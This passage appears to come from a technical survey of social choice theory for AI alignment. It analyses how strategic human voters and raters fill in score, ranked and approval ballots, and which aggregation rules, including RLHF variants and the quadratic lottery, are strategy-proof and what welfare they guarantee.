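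*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) argues that after RLHF has finished, giving more weight to some sources of data could still raise welfare, and giving more to others could lower it. RLHF ensures only that these effects cancel out on average, whereas maximising welfare would require each of them to be zero.

There is no agreed best way to ask people how strong their preferences are. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* suggests that future work could give people a fixed budget and ask how much they would pay for a better response, or infer their ratings from choices between lotteries. A fixed budget keeps richer people from counting for more, as they would if they spent their own money. The lottery method follows the definition of utility directly, but each answer takes more thought than choosing between two responses.

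## How do strategic voters fill in score and ranked ballots?

Asking people how strongly they feel is useful only if they answer honestly. A strategic voter submits the ballot she expects to get her the best result, even if it misrepresents her preferences. On a score ballot, the obvious tactic is to exaggerate how strongly she feels, but voters can use tactics on ranked ballots too.

### When both sides know the numbers

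Suppose the hundred people in the running example know that 55 of them rank the options RWF and 45 rank them FWR, and that W is worth 0.9 to everyone. On honest score ballots, W wins with 90 points, against 55 for R and 45 for F. The 55 can make R win instead by giving W a 0, which changes the totals to 55 for R, 45 for F and 40.5 for W. The best reply for the 45 is to give W a 1, but that raises W only to 45 points, so R still wins.

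If W were worth 0.3 to everyone, both groups would have the same reasons to submit these ballots, so the organisers couldn't tell the two cases apart. R can also win without every majority voter being strategic. If the minority gives W a 1, R wins as long as 44 of the 55 majority voters give W a 0, even if the other 11 honestly give it 0.9.

Under Borda, honest ballots elect R, but W wins by 145 points to 110 if the 45 switch to WFR, as in the earlier example of Borda failing Arrow's independence condition. The 55 can undo this by ranking W last. R then wins with 110 points, against 100 for F and 90 for W. But this is dangerous, because it puts F second on 55 ballots. If the 45 go back to ranking F first, F wins with 145 points, which is the worst result for the 55.

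This contest has no stable outcome. Whatever the 55 do, they give W and F at least 55 points between them, so one of the two gets at least 28. If the 45 all rank that option first, it gets another 90 points and beats R, which can't have more than 110. But once the 45 have chosen their ballots, the 55 can always divide their second places so that R stays ahead of both rivals.

Pairwise majority elects R in every case. As long as the 55 rank R first, it beats each of the others by 55 to 45, so the 45 can't stop it and the 55 have no reason to lie. Under negative voting, W wins with 100 points when everyone votes against their worst option. If the 55 voted against W instead, F would win, so they don't vote against W even if it is worth only 0.3 to them.

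| Rule | Honest winner, W worth 0.9 | Honest winner, W worth 0.3 | Winner when both groups are strategic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | R | R | R |
| Pairwise majority | R | R | R |
| Borda | R | R | No stable result |
| Negative voting | W | W | W |
| Approval, honest cut-off of ½ | W | R | R |
| Score totals | W | R | R |

Approval and score ballots select the best option in both cases when voters are honest, but no rule in the table selects it in both cases when voters are strategic.

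The last column assumes that each group acts together. A weaker test of stability is Nash equilibrium, in which no voter can gain by changing only her own ballot. The honest score ballots pass this test, because W leads by 35 points and no voter can move it by more than one. Laslier (2006) observes in *Strategic approval voting in a large electorate* that nearly all sets of ballots in which one option has a clear lead also pass. With many voters, the test therefore rules out very little.

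Basteck's *Scoring Rules and Implementation in Iteratively Undominated Strategies* uses a stricter test that requires no coordination. It removes every ballot that never does better than some other ballot and sometimes does worse, then repeats this with the remaining ballots. In the running example with approval voting, the first round leaves only ballots that tick the voter's favourite and omit her worst option. R is then certain of 55 ticks and F of 45, so all voters can work out that F has lost. The 55 voters who favour R no longer tick W, because doing so could only help W beat R. The other 45 tick W for the same reason, since they prefer W to R. R ends up with 55 ticks and W with 45.

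Using this test, Basteck finds that Borda follows the majority between two options when everyone agrees the third is the worst. Approval voting does so in a wider set of cases, whenever everyone prefers one particular option to the third. However, an option can lose under approval voting because it has become more popular, which cannot happen under Borda.

### Close races

Voters usually don't know the exact split. A strategic voter then has to consider the situations in which her ballot would change the result, called pivotal events. For approval voting with three options, Durand, Macé and Nunez (2019), in *Analysis of Approval Voting in Poisson Games*, work out when a voter should tick her middle option as well as her favourite. Let *u* be its utility to her, *p* the chance of a near-tie for first place between her favourite and the middle option, and *q* the chance of one between the middle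 option and her worst. An extra tick costs her 1 − *u* in the first event and gains her *u* in the second, each multiplied by ½ because one vote either makes or breaks a tie. Leaving aside three-way ties, she should tick the middle option if

*u* > *p* / (*p* + *q*)

If a voter thinks both races are equally likely to be close, the cut-off is ½, the value assumed for honest voters in the table above, and her ballot still reflects how strong her preferences are. But if a member of the larger group thinks a near-tie between R and W is 20 times as likely as one between W and F, the cut-off is 20/21, or about 0.95, and she leaves W out whether she values it at 0.9 or 0.3.

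To calculate these chances, Roger Myerson developed a model in which the number of voters is itself uncertain. In a Poisson game, the probability that exactly *k* people vote is

e^(−*n*) × *n*^*k* / *k*!

where *n* is the expected number. Each voter's preferences are drawn independently from known proportions. With 100 expected voters and the proportions of the running example, F's supporters would outnumber R's about 15% of the time.

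As the expected number of voters *n* grows, all near-ties become rare, but at different speeds. Myerson measures this speed by the event's magnitude, the limit of log(probability)/*n*. If one race has a magnitude of −0.01 and another −0.02, the probabilities of a near-tie with 1,000 expected voters are roughly e^(−10) and e^(−20), ignoring factors that change more slowly. The first race is then about 22,000 times as likely to be close. A strategic voter can therefore disregard the second unless the first gives her no reason to choose between two ballots.

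Myerson's 2002 comparison of scoring rules uses this model to find the equilibria in large elections. Under plurality, if nobody expects W to be in contention, nobody votes for it and it loses as expected, even if everybody likes it. Negative voting, in which each person votes against one option, removes these "discriminatory" equilibria but creates the opposite problem. Suppose everyone hates the third option. If people assumed it couldn't win, R's supporters would vote against F and F's supporters against R, and the hated option would win with no votes against it. Some people therefore have to use their only vote to stop it.

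Plurality also favours a side with one option over a side with two similar ones, and negative voting does the reverse. Suppose that two of the three options are nearly identical, and their supporters treat them alike. If a share *Q* of voters prefers the lone option, it gets *Q* points per voter and the two copies split the rest equally. It wins if *Q* is greater than the average of the rule's three point values, which is ⅓ for plurality, ½ for Borda and ⅔ for negative voting. Myerson (1999), in *Theoretical comparisons of electoral systems*, attributes this threshold to Gary Cox, who used it to study how candidates choose their positions. A threshold of ½ means the majority wins. The majority also wins here under approval voting, since each side can tick all the options it likes. These thresholds matter for consultations like those run on Polis and All Our Ideas, because lists of statements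 written by the public are likely to contain near-copies. But Borda's neutrality depends on voters treating the copies alike. In the earlier example of a reworded F, everyone ranked the copy just below the original, and the extra option helped F.

### Why a fine scale turns into approval voting

Núñez and Laslier (2014), in *Preference Intensity Representation*, prove that in large elections with strategic voters, a ballot with scores from 0 to 100 conveys no more about voters' preferences than an approval ballot, despite its finer scale.

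Their theorem applies to rules that add up points. They call a ballot extremal if it is not a mixture of other available ballots and does not amount to an abstention. For example, the ballot that gives R 100, W 90 and F 0 is a mixture of two others:

(100, 90, 0) = 0.9 × (100, 100, 0) + 0.1 × (100, 0, 0)

With three options, the extremal ballots on this scale are the six that give each option either 0 or 100 and don't give all three the same score. These are the six useful approval ballots with every point multiplied by 100. Núñez and Laslier show that two rules are strategically equivalent in large elections if their extremal ballots are the same apart from such a change of scale. Two positional scoring rules are equivalent only if their extremal ballots match in this way.

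In a large electorate, any particular gap between two leading options is about as likely as a slightly larger or smaller one, so the chance that *x* points for option W will change the result grows in proportion to *x*. Each additional point is therefore as helpful or harmful to the voter as the first. A score of 90 has the same expected effect as a lottery that gives W 100 points with probability 0.9 and none otherwise, so it can't be better than both 0 and 100.

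Adding more steps to the scale therefore doesn't prevent overstating, and a rule designed to prevent it has to change the extremal ballots. The (A,B)-rule with A = ¼ and B = ¾ changes them, since nobody can give the middle option 0 or 1. Adding a third choice of ½ to that rule would make no difference in a large election, because (1, ½, 0) is an equal mixture of (1, ¼, 0) and (1, ¾, 0).

With few voters, the reasoning breaks down because some gaps can be much more likely than others. Suppose three people use a scale from 0 to 10, and one of them prefers R to W to F. She gives R 10 and F 0, and thinks the other two have produced one of two sets of totals:

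| Totals from the other two | If she gives W 0 | If she gives W 5 | If she gives W 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R 10, W 12, F 5 | R wins | R wins | W wins |
| R 2, W 12, F 15 | F wins | W wins | W wins |

A score of 5 is better than either end of the scale because it protects her from F in the second case without making her lose R in the first. *Overstating*, an earlier version of the paper, also finds that voters in small electorates need not overstate, but it finds that a larger set of grades hardly changes which options can win. A finer scale is therefore more likely to produce informative ballots in a panel of ten than in a survey of a thousand, although it may not change the result in either.

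### Ticking boxes with a leader in mind

If fine scales reduce to approval voting, they can record how strongly strategic voters prefer an option only if approval ballots can. In Laslier's model of a large electorate, strategic approval ballots contain no information about intensity. Each recorded vote has a small, independent chance of being lost, so any race could be close, but the most likely close race for any option other than the expected leader is against that leader. A voter should therefore approve every option she prefers to the leader, and approve the leader only if she prefers it to its strongest challenger.

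In the running example, an honest opinion poll would give W 90, R 55 and F 45. Members of the larger group prefer R, the strongest challenger, to W, the leader, so they tick only R. Members of the smaller group tick both F and W. The result is 55 for R and 45 each for W and F, and applying the rule again with R as the leader changes nothing. A single poll was enough to lose the information about W, without an organised campaign. Laslier proves that an equilibrium of this kind elects the Condorcet winner if there is one. The ballots depend only on the order of preferences, so the result is ordinal even though the ballot is cardinal.

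Durand and colleagues show that this result depends on where the uncertainty comes from. If it comes from turnout, the totals for different options move together. W and F get their ticks from the same 45 people, so if more of those people vote than expected, both can overtake R. A member of the larger group then has a reason to tick W to help it beat F, and the reason is stronger the more she values W.

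In the equilibria they study, which must survive small errors in voters' beliefs, two options are the main contenders and everyone ticks exactly one of them. Whether a voter also ticks the third option may depend only on her ranking or also on the intensity of her preferences. Laslier's assumption about which races matter most never holds in these equilibria. But for every set of rankings that has a Condorcet winner, they find a range of utilities with an equilibrium in which the ballots depend on intensity and the Condorcet winner is still elected.

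### Averaging answers on a single scale

Some questions have a range of possible answers, such as how cautious an assistant should be on a scale from 0 to 1. An organiser might ask everyone for a number and use the average. In *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, Renault and Trannoy (2011) analyse this rule for people who each have an ideal point and like a result less the further it is from that point in either direction.

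A strategic voter should answer 1 if she expects the average to be below her ideal and 0 if she expects it to be above. Only a voter who can bring the average exactly to her ideal should give an answer in between. In a large population, the average settles at the level *y* where the share of people who want more than *y* equals *y*.

Suppose 60 people want a value of 0.3 and 40 want 0.8. If everyone answers honestly, the average is 0.5. If everyone is strategic, the 60 answer 0, the 40 answer 1, and the average is 0.4. If the 40 wanted only 0.5, the honest average would fall to 0.38, but the strategic average would still be 0.4. Strategic answers show whether each person wants a value above or below the result, but not how far above or below.

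This still gives minorities some protection, since the result is 0.4 while the median answer, which the majority would choose, is 0.3. Renault and Trannoy also find a limit on the bias from strategic voting. If the result is *y*, a share *y* of people want at least *y*, so the average ideal is at least *y*². When the average ideal is 0.5, the result therefore can't be above √0.5, or about 0.71, and by symmetry it can't be below about 0.29. With the same average, the median could be anywhere from 0 to 1. But when opinion is lopsided, with an average ideal below ¼ or above ¾, the strategic result may be further from that average than the median is.

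The mean ratings in OpenAI's CoVal dataset have a similar structure, although they feed into a larger formula. Voters may be less strategic in practice than the theory predicts, since an experiment cited by Renault and Trannoy produced results between those expected from honest voting and those expected from strategic voting.

### Groups that vote as a block

Groups, like individuals, can overstate their preferences. *The Winner-Take-All Dilemma* (Kikuchi and Koriyama, 2022) studies votes between two options in which each group has a fixed weight and decides how to allocate it. A group can divide its weight in proportion to its members' votes, or give it all to the majority's choice, as most US states do in presidential elections. A group split 55–45 that gives all its weight to one option votes as if it were split 100–0, much like an individual who reports a weak preference as a strong one.

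Kikuchi and Koriyama prove that voting as a bloc is best for each group whatever the others do. But if no group has half the total weight, another set of rules would make every group better off.

To see why, take three groups of 100 people. On every question, two groups lean 55–45 towards one option and the third is unanimous for the other, with the groups taking turns to be unanimous. If all vote as blocks, the two narrow majorities win by 200 to 100. If all divide their votes, the unanimous group wins by 190 to 110. Measure a group's gain by the number of members who get their way minus the number who don't:

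| What the groups do | One group's gain over three questions |
|---|---|
| All vote as blocks | 10 + 10 − 100 = −80 |
| All divide their votes | −10 − 10 + 100 = 80 |
| This group votes as a block and the others divide | 10 + 10 + 100 = 120 |

Each group tries for the 120, and all of them end up with −80. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which the choice that is best for each party is bad for all of them together. Kikuchi and Koriyama show that when there are many groups whose preferences are independent and favour neither option in advance, dividing in proportion is better for every group than any other rule they could all share. The organiser of a consultation can avoid the dilemma by setting one rule for all groups in advance.

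### Averaging what people want from a machine

Researchers studying self-driving cars have also been concerned about strategic reporting. The Moral Machine project asked millions of people to choose between two outcomes of an unavoidable crash. Noothigattu and colleagues proposed turning each person's choices into a preference vector, a list of weights on features of the outcomes. The car would average these vectors and choose the outcome with the highest score under the average.

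*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) tests this method in a simple model. The population has two groups, and the minority makes up a share α < 1/2. Everyone in a group has the same vector, and all vectors have length 1. The options are random, with every direction equally likely, so two groups whose vectors are at an angle φ disagree about a fraction φ/180° of all pairs of options.

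When everyone is honest, the average vector lies between the two groups' vectors, closer to the majority's. If ψ is its angle from the majority's vector, the minority gets its way in a share ψ/φ of the disputed cases, where

tan ψ = α sin φ / (1 − α + α cos φ)

| Angle between the groups | Disputes won by a minority of 30% | Disputes won by a minority of 45% |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 30% | 45% |
| 90° | 26% | 44% |
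| 150° | 13% | 36% |
| 170° | 4% | 21% |

The minority always wins less than its share of the population, and the shortfall grows as the groups move further apart. When the two groups' vectors point in nearly opposite directions, they mostly cancel out, and the remainder mainly reflects the majority.

Feffer and colleagues regard this as unfair, but it isn't necessarily a mistake. If vectors of equal length mean that people have equal stakes, the average vector always picks the option with the higher total utility. Someone who accepts adding utilities should accept that a minority with directly opposed views usually loses. The complaint is about adding utilities, or about treating everyone's stakes as equal.

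The result under strategic voting is harder to defend. Whatever vector the minority reports, the majority can tilt its own vector away from it just enough to make the average point exactly in the majority's preferred direction. This is always possible because the majority is larger. The majority therefore wins every dispute in any equilibrium where neither group randomises. A 45% minority whose preferred direction is 90° from the majority's would win 44% of disputes if both groups reported honestly, but wins none when both vote strategically.

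Such an equilibrium exists only if the angle between the groups is less than

180° − arcsin(α / (1 − α))

This limit is about 125° for a minority of 45% and about 155° for a minority of 30%. Beyond it, each group always has a reason to change its report in response to the other's, much as the two sides do under Borda in the running example.

The model gives people more opportunity to manipulate than Moral Machine did, because its groups report vectors directly and know each other's size. Moral Machine's participants answered a series of pairwise questions and would have had to distort many answers consistently. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that group members would behave this way without colluding if they knew the group sizes and the direction of the average. But in a population of millions, one person's report barely moves the average, so she has little reason to work out the best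 lie.

### Who gains from insincere voting?

An insincere ballot that helps one voter may help or harm others. In *The Welfare Economics of Tactical Voting in Democracies*, Demeze, Moyouwou and Pongou (2016) count how many people gain when strategic voting changes the winner under a positional scoring rule. They consider only results where no group of voters could all do better by changing their ballots together.

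In one example, three voters rank the options XYZ, two rank them YZX and two rank them ZYX. If everyone votes honestly under plurality rule, X wins with three votes. If the two YZX voters switch to Z, Z wins with four. Four of the seven voters prefer Z to X.

With three options and a large electorate, the share of people who gain has these limits:

| Rule | Smallest share who gain | Largest share who gain |
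|---|---|---|
| Plurality | ½ | ⅔ |
| Borda | ½ | ⅔ |
| Negative voting | ⅓ | Everyone |

Under plurality, strategic voting can't leave a majority worse off than honest voting would, because that majority could elect the honest winner by all voting for it. Under negative voting, where each voter votes against one option, strategic voting can benefit everyone, because honest votes may not separate the best option from the second best. If everyone prefers X to Y and Y to Z, and all vote against Z, then X and Y tie, and a tie-break might elect Y. If a few people vote against Y instead, X wins and everyone is better off.

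These limits make insincere voting under plurality and Borda look fairly harmless, but for Borda they apply only where a stable result exists, and the running example has none. Demeze and colleagues also count people without measuring how much each one gains or loses. On the score ballots at the start of this section, overstating changed the result from W to R, which was better for 55 people and worse for 45 but reduced total welfare from 90 to 55.

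## Can honest reporting be best whatever others do?

The best way to exaggerate on a score ballot depends on how a voter expects others to vote. Under a strategy-proof rule, she could never do better by misreporting her preferences, whatever others did. But the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem shows that when at least three options can win, the only strategy-proof rules that pick a winner from rankings without using chance are dictatorships.

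Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen note that the theorem also holds for score ballots, and Gibbard's own 1973 version covers ballots of every kind. With any kind of ballot, if three or more options can win and nobody is a dictator, some voter with some preferences has no ballot that is best however the others vote.

### Why a single winner can't depend on strength

A voter's menu is the set of options she can make win by changing her own ballot while everyone else's ballots stay fixed. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* uses this idea, which comes from Salvador Barberà and Bezalel Peleg, to describe strategy-proof rules. A rule is strategy-proof exactly when each voter always gets her favourite option from a menu that her own ballot can't change.

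Score totals fail this test. Suppose the other ballots in the running example give R 54 points, W 54.5 and F 45. A voter in the larger group who gives R a 1 can elect R by giving W a 0, or elect W by giving it a high score, so R and W are both on her menu. She prefers R, but if she honestly gives W 0.9, W wins by 55.4 to 55.

If a rule passes the test and doesn't use chance, a voter can't change the winner by lowering her score for W from 0.9 to 0.3 while keeping the same order, because her favorite option on a given menu depends only on her ranking. Her scores therefore affect the winner only through the ranking they give. This makes the rule ordinal, so the theorem for rankings applies to it.

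### Letting chance decide

This argument is weaker if chance is allowed, because the items on a menu can then be lotteries. A voter choosing between W for certain and a coin toss between R and F should take W if it is worth more than ½ to her, so her choice does depend on how much she values W.

Gibbard showed in 1977 that, when ballots are rankings, every strategy-proof lottery is equivalent to picking a simpler rule at random and applying it. Each simpler rule either uses only one voter's ballot, for example by tossing a coin between her top two options, or chooses between two options fixed in advance.

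Most organisers would also want unanimity, which means that an option wins for certain if everyone ranks it first. A rule that can elect only two options violates this whenever everyone prefers a third. A coin toss between one voter's top two options violates it half the time. With three or more options, the only lottery left is random dictatorship, which draws a voter at random and elects her favourite. (The draw can favour some voters over others, but the organiser has to fix the odds in advance.)

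Aanund Hylland extended this result in 1980 to ballots that record utilities. Even if voters report how strongly they feel, and the lottery may use their reports in any way, only random dictatorship satisfies both strategy-proofness and unanimity. In the running example, random dictatorship elects R with probability 55% and F with probability 45%, and never elects W. Expected welfare is 50.5 whether W is worth 0.9 or 0.3. A strategy-proof rule that responds to strength must therefore violate unanimity by sometimes failing to elect the option everyone prefers.

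### The quadratic lottery

Uriel Feige and Moshe Tennenholtz designed a rule of this kind for three options, which Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen call the quadratic lottery. It draws one voter at random. Suppose she values her options at 1, *v* and 0, and reports *x* for the middle one. The options then win with these probabilities:

| Option | Probability |
|---|---|
| Her favourite | (4 − *x*²)/6 |
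| Her middle option | (1 + 2*x*)/6 |
| Her last option | (1 − *x*)²/6 |

The probabilities add up to 1 for any *x*, and her expected utility is

(4 − *x*²)/6 + *v*(1 + 2*x*)/6

The derivative with respect to *x* is (*v* − *x*)/3. It is positive when *x* is below *v* and negative when *x* is above it, so her best report is *x* = *v*. A false report leaves her worse off by (*x* − *v*)²/6. She can't gain by misstating her order either, because the option she places higher never has the smaller chance.

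Under the rule, she faces a series of trades. Raising *x* slightly gives the middle option a little more probability, which comes from her favourite and her last option in the ratio *x* to 1 − *x*. She is giving up a gamble that yields her favourite with probability *x*, and her last option otherwise, in exchange for the middle option. By the definition of utility, she should accept this trade as long as *x* is below *v*, so she should raise *x* until it equals *v*.

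Everyone in the running example reports the same value for W, so we can calculate how the rule performs:

| Rule | Chance of W if it is worth 0.9 | Expected welfare | Chance of W if it is worth 0.3 | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 0% | 50.5 | 0% | 50.5 |
| Random voter, coin toss between her top two | 50% | 70.3 | 50% | 40.3 |
| Quadratic lottery | 47% | 68.9 | 27% | 45.0 |
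| Score totals, if everyone is honest | 100% | 90 | 0% | 55 |

The quadratic lottery is the only strategy-proof rule in the table that gives W a smaller chance when people value it less. But it does much worse than honest score totals in both cases, and worse than random dictatorship when W is worth 0.3.

Because the rule is random, it can pick an unpopular option even when nobody disagrees. If all 100 people valued R at 1 and the other two options at almost 0, R would win only about two-thirds of the time. The incentive to be honest is also weak. A voter who values W at 0.9 and reports 0 loses 0.135 if the rule draws her ballot, but with 100 voters her average loss is only 0.00135. Someone who misunderstands the formula, or who likes to make a point, therefore loses almost nothing by exaggerating. And a public consultation that asked a thousand people and then followed one of them would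 be hard to defend to the rest.

### How much welfare honesty costs

Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen measure a rule by the share of the best possible welfare that it guarantees in the worst case, which is 1 divided by its distortion. They use the 0-to-1 scale and require that honesty maximise each voter's expected utility whatever the others report. With three options and many voters, they find these guarantees:

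| Strategy-proof rule | Guaranteed share of the best welfare |
|---|---|
| Choosing an option at random | 33.3% |
| Random dictatorship | 50% |
| Best ordinal rule that uses one randomly drawn ballot | Between 61.0% and 61.1% |
| Best ordinal rule | Between 61.6% and 64.1% |
| Quadratic lottery | 61.8% |
| Quadratic lottery 71% of the time, random dictatorship 29% | More than 66.0% |

The mixture in the last row beats every strategy-proof rule based on rankings, so recording the strength of preferences can raise welfare even under the strictest standard of honesty. The proven advantage is only about two percentage points, but it could be larger, because nobody knows the best strategy-proof rule that uses scores. Gibbard's 1977 theorem describes all the strategy-proof lotteries for rankings, but no such description exists yet for utilities.

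Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen prove that no strategy-proof rule can guarantee 94% of the maximum welfare. Suppose two voters rank the options RWF and a third ranks them FWR, with W worth 0.7 to the first voter and 0.8 to the other two. Welfare is 2.3 for W, 2 for R and 1 for F. A rule that delivers 94% of 2.3 must elect W with probability at least 0.54, so the first voter gets at most 0.54 × 0.7 + 0.46, or about 0.84. If she claims that W is worth almost nothing to her, R appears to be the best option. To deliver 94% of R's reported welfare, the rule must favour R so heavily that she gets at least 0.88, which is more than she gets by reporting honestly.

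The guarantees get worse as the number of options, *m*, grows. Random dictatorship guarantees a share of the best option's welfare of order 1/*m*. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen improve this to order *m*^(−3/4) with a rule that picks an option at random three-quarters of the time and otherwise picks one of a random voter's √*m* favourites. If the best option is near the top of many ballots, the second part of the rule has a fair chance of picking it. Otherwise, either its welfare is low or voters like many options, so a random choice does reasonably well.

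Lee (2013) gives a rule that reaches order *m*^(−2/3) in *Maximization of Relative Social Welfare on Truthful Cardinal Voting Schemes*. Half the time the rule uses random dictatorship, and otherwise it picks one of a random voter's *m*^(1/3) favourites. Lee says no strategy-proof rule can improve on this order, but the proof he relies on covers only ordinal rules and rules that use one randomly drawn ballot. A rule that combines several people's scores might do better.

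Both rules use only rankings. If the lottery need not be strategy-proof, the best one based on rankings guarantees a share of order 1/√*m*. With 1,000 options, and ignoring constants, that is about 1/32, compared with 1/100 for Lee's rule.

### Means and medians on a single scale

The theorems above assume that voters may have any preferences. If the options instead lie on a single scale, such as levels of caution from 0 to 100, and each person prefers results closer to her ideal, some rules are strategy-proof without relying on chance or a dictator. The best known of these rules chooses the median of the ideals people report.

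Suppose five people have ideals of 20, 40, 50, 60 and 90. The mean is 52, and the person at 60 can raise it to exactly 60 by reporting 100. The median is 50, and reporting 100 doesn't change it. She can move the median only by reporting less than 50, which takes it further from her ideal. Likewise, the person at 20 can't lower the median by reporting 0, because his honest report is already below it.

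The median achieves this by using only which side of the result each person is on. If the person at 90 wanted 55 instead, the median would still be 50. Whether ignoring distance loses welfare depends on how much people lose as the result moves away from the level they want. If everyone loses the same amount for each point of distance, the median gives the highest total welfare. In the example, the distances add up to 90 at the median and 92 at the mean. If the harm grows with the square of the distance, the mean is best. If the person at 90 cares ten times as much about each point as the others do, 90 is the best level, but the median cannot take this into account.

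Using the median instead of the mean in a dataset such as CoVal would limit the effect of any one extreme rating, but it wouldn't guarantee that honest reporting is a participant's best strategy. Several criteria count towards each response's score, so a participant might misreport on one to make up for losing on another.

### Median weights in reward models

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies the median to RLHF. In its setup, each person values a response by a weighted sum of its features and makes *n* comparisons. She can answer as though she had different weights. The aim is to train a model that maximises average welfare.

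They first show that existing methods reward this kind of misreporting. In one example, the first of two people cares only about feature 1 and the second only about feature 2. Response a has half a unit of each feature, and response b has three-quarters of a unit of feature 1 and none of feature 2. With honest weights, a totals 1 and b totals 0.75, so the model learns to produce a, which is worth 0.5 to the first person. If she answers as though she disliked feature 2 as much as she likes feature 1, the weights on feature 2 cancel out and the model learns to produce b instead. Response b is worth 0.75 to her and nothing to the second person, so total welfare falls from 1 to 0.75.

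They also construct a case in which one person, in a group of any size, reduces welfare from nearly the highest possible level to almost nothing. She claims a very strong preference for a feature that nobody, including her, cares about, because it comes with something she slightly wants. The case requires everyone else's preferences to be so weak that their total is no more than one person is allowed to claim. If everyone's best and worst options were fixed at 1 and 0, a single voter could not outweigh a large group in this way.

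Strategy-proof methods can do just as badly. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with *k* people, such a method may deliver only 1/*k* of the best possible welfare. If the method doesn't use chance, it has to be a dictatorship. Suppose that, in a group of 100, the dictator values R at 1 and W at slightly less, while everyone else values W at 1 and R at 0. R wins with a total welfare of 1, compared with almost 100 for W.

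Their argument for lotteries is less complete. They treat every strategy-proof lottery as a mixture of dictatorships and rules that can elect only two options. This leaves out the coin toss between one voter's top two options, which does well in their example, where each person has a different favourite and everyone shares a second choice. However, the coin toss would fail too if the shared choice came third on every ballot, below two options that nobody else wanted.

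To do better, they add assumptions and propose a method called Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates). It has four steps:

1. Estimate each person's weights from her own comparisons.
2. Draw a margin of error around each estimate.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across people, and repeat this for every set of weights within the margins.
4. Train the model to do as well as possible under the least favourable of these medians.

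If the method had people's exact weights, honesty would always be best. In practice, it estimates them, and an error can make a weak liking look like a dislike, so someone with a weak preference may gain by exaggerating it. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the gain from any misreport is at most of order κ√(*d*/*n*), where *d* is the number of features, *n* is the number of comparisons, and κ is smaller when a person's comparisons cover more of what the model could do. Making four times as many comparisons halves this limit.

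The loss of welfare is at most of order

√(*d*/*k*) + *ck*√(*d*/*n*)

where *c* depends on how well the comparisons cover the best policy. The first term falls as more people take part. The second rises, unless each person makes many more comparisons. With ten features, 1,000 people and 20 comparisons each, the second term is about 700 even before multiplying by *c*, far more than there is to lose on any reasonable scale. The guarantee therefore says nothing about a consultation of the size that OpenAI ran, although the method might still work well there.

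The method also assumes that a model can combine any level of one feature with any level of another, such as maximum detail with maximum caution. If so, the best policy sets each feature to its maximum if its median weight is positive and to its minimum if the median is negative. A majority vote on direction then decides each feature, and the size of people's weights doesn't matter.

Suppose 55 people give more detail a weight of −0.1 and 45 people give it 0.9, which are the losses and gains from choosing W over R in the running example when W is worth 0.9. The weights add up to 35, so more detail would raise welfare, but the median is −0.1, so the model learns to give as little detail as it can. The proof that welfare approaches its maximum relies on the median being close to the average when many people take part, which is true if opinions are spread symmetrically. Here the average is 0.35,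 but the median stays at −0.1 however many people take part in these proportions.

### Settling each request by a vote

*Algorithmic Impact* takes people's weights as known and studies which ways of combining them are strategy-proof. Each request to the model is a choice between two responses. The paper summarises the model's behaviour by its impact, a list of how much of each feature its choices deliver across all the requests it will receive. A person's welfare is the sum of these amounts, each multiplied by her weight for that feature.

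In what the paper calls voting by issues, each person's weights determine which of two responses she would choose for each request, and the method counts these choices separately for each request. The model can give the response that the majority chooses, or give each response as often as people choose it. Either way, extra support for a response must never make the model less likely to give it. The paper proves that every such method is strategy-proof and respects unanimity. Exaggerating is useless because the method uses only the direction of each preference. This doesn't contradict Gibbard's theorems, because each vote has only two options and people's welfare adds up across requests.

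Random dictatorship belongs to this family, and in this setting no one has to draw a voter. Except in extreme cases, a single model that varies its answers can give everyone the same expected welfare as the draw would. If 55% of people want a request refused and 45% want it answered, the model might refuse about 55% of the time. This suits an assistant that handles millions of requests better than an election, although users may object to getting different answers to the same question.

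Since these methods ignore strength, a large majority with weak preferences can outvote a small group with very strong ones. The paper proves that, for this reason, the welfare loss under random dictatorship has no upper limit. The loss was limited in all four datasets tested, which cover kidney allocation, food donations, trolley dilemmas and responses from language models. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed about direction and differed in strength, so a vote on direction did little harm. But the researchers estimated strength from how consistently people chose, which can't separate caring more from choosing more consistently.

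The paper also finds that ordinary RLHF is strategy-proof if people choose without error. This seems to conflict with RLHF's equivalence to Borda, which voters can manipulate. But in *Algorithmic Impact*, the model chooses each response about as often as people do, and it faces the same kinds of requests in use as in training. Developers who use RLHF usually train the model towards the highest reward instead, and this step elects the Borda winner.

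The condition that people choose without error matters too. In the earlier example with β = 5, a voter who weakly prefers R to W picks R only about 62% of the time. If the model's answers follow the share of choices, she would do better to pick R every time, since each choice of W makes the model produce W more often. So pooled comparisons are strategy-proof when they contain no information about the strength of preferences, but people have a reason to misreport when the comparisons do contain it.

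### What pairwise data rule out

A consultation on three or more options might instead collect only pairwise choices and use them to pick one option, perhaps by lottery. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, show that random dictatorship is then impossible, because pairwise data don't determine how many people rank each option first. For example, suppose half of a population ranks the options RWF and the other half FWR. Every pair splits 50–50, and R and F each get half the first places. If half rank them WRF and half FRW, every pair still splits 50–50, but W and F each get half the first places.

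Together with Gibbard's 1977 theorem, this means that no rule for three or more options that uses only the totals from pairwise choices can be both strategy-proof and unanimous. One strategy-proof rule without unanimity picks two options at random and elects the majority winner between them. Under this rule, an option that everyone ranks first would win only two-thirds of the time with three options, and 10% of the time with 20.

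Kim and colleagues settle for a weaker property, population-bounded manipulability. It limits how high all the people who share a favourite can push its probability of winning by misreporting. Under their method, if those people make up a share *w* of the population, they can't push this probability above (*w* + 1)/2. Kim and colleagues note that the property differs from strategy-proofness, because it limits how much influence a group can gain but doesn't remove an individual's reason to lie.

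The method finds each option's lowest vote share in any pairwise contest. An option that gets only 45% of the votes against some rival can't be the favourite of more than 45% of people, so this lowest share is an upper limit on how many people have the option as their favourite. The method then chooses each option with probability proportional to its limit. In the running example, the limits are 55% for R and 45% each for W and F, so R wins with probability 38% and W and F with 31% each.

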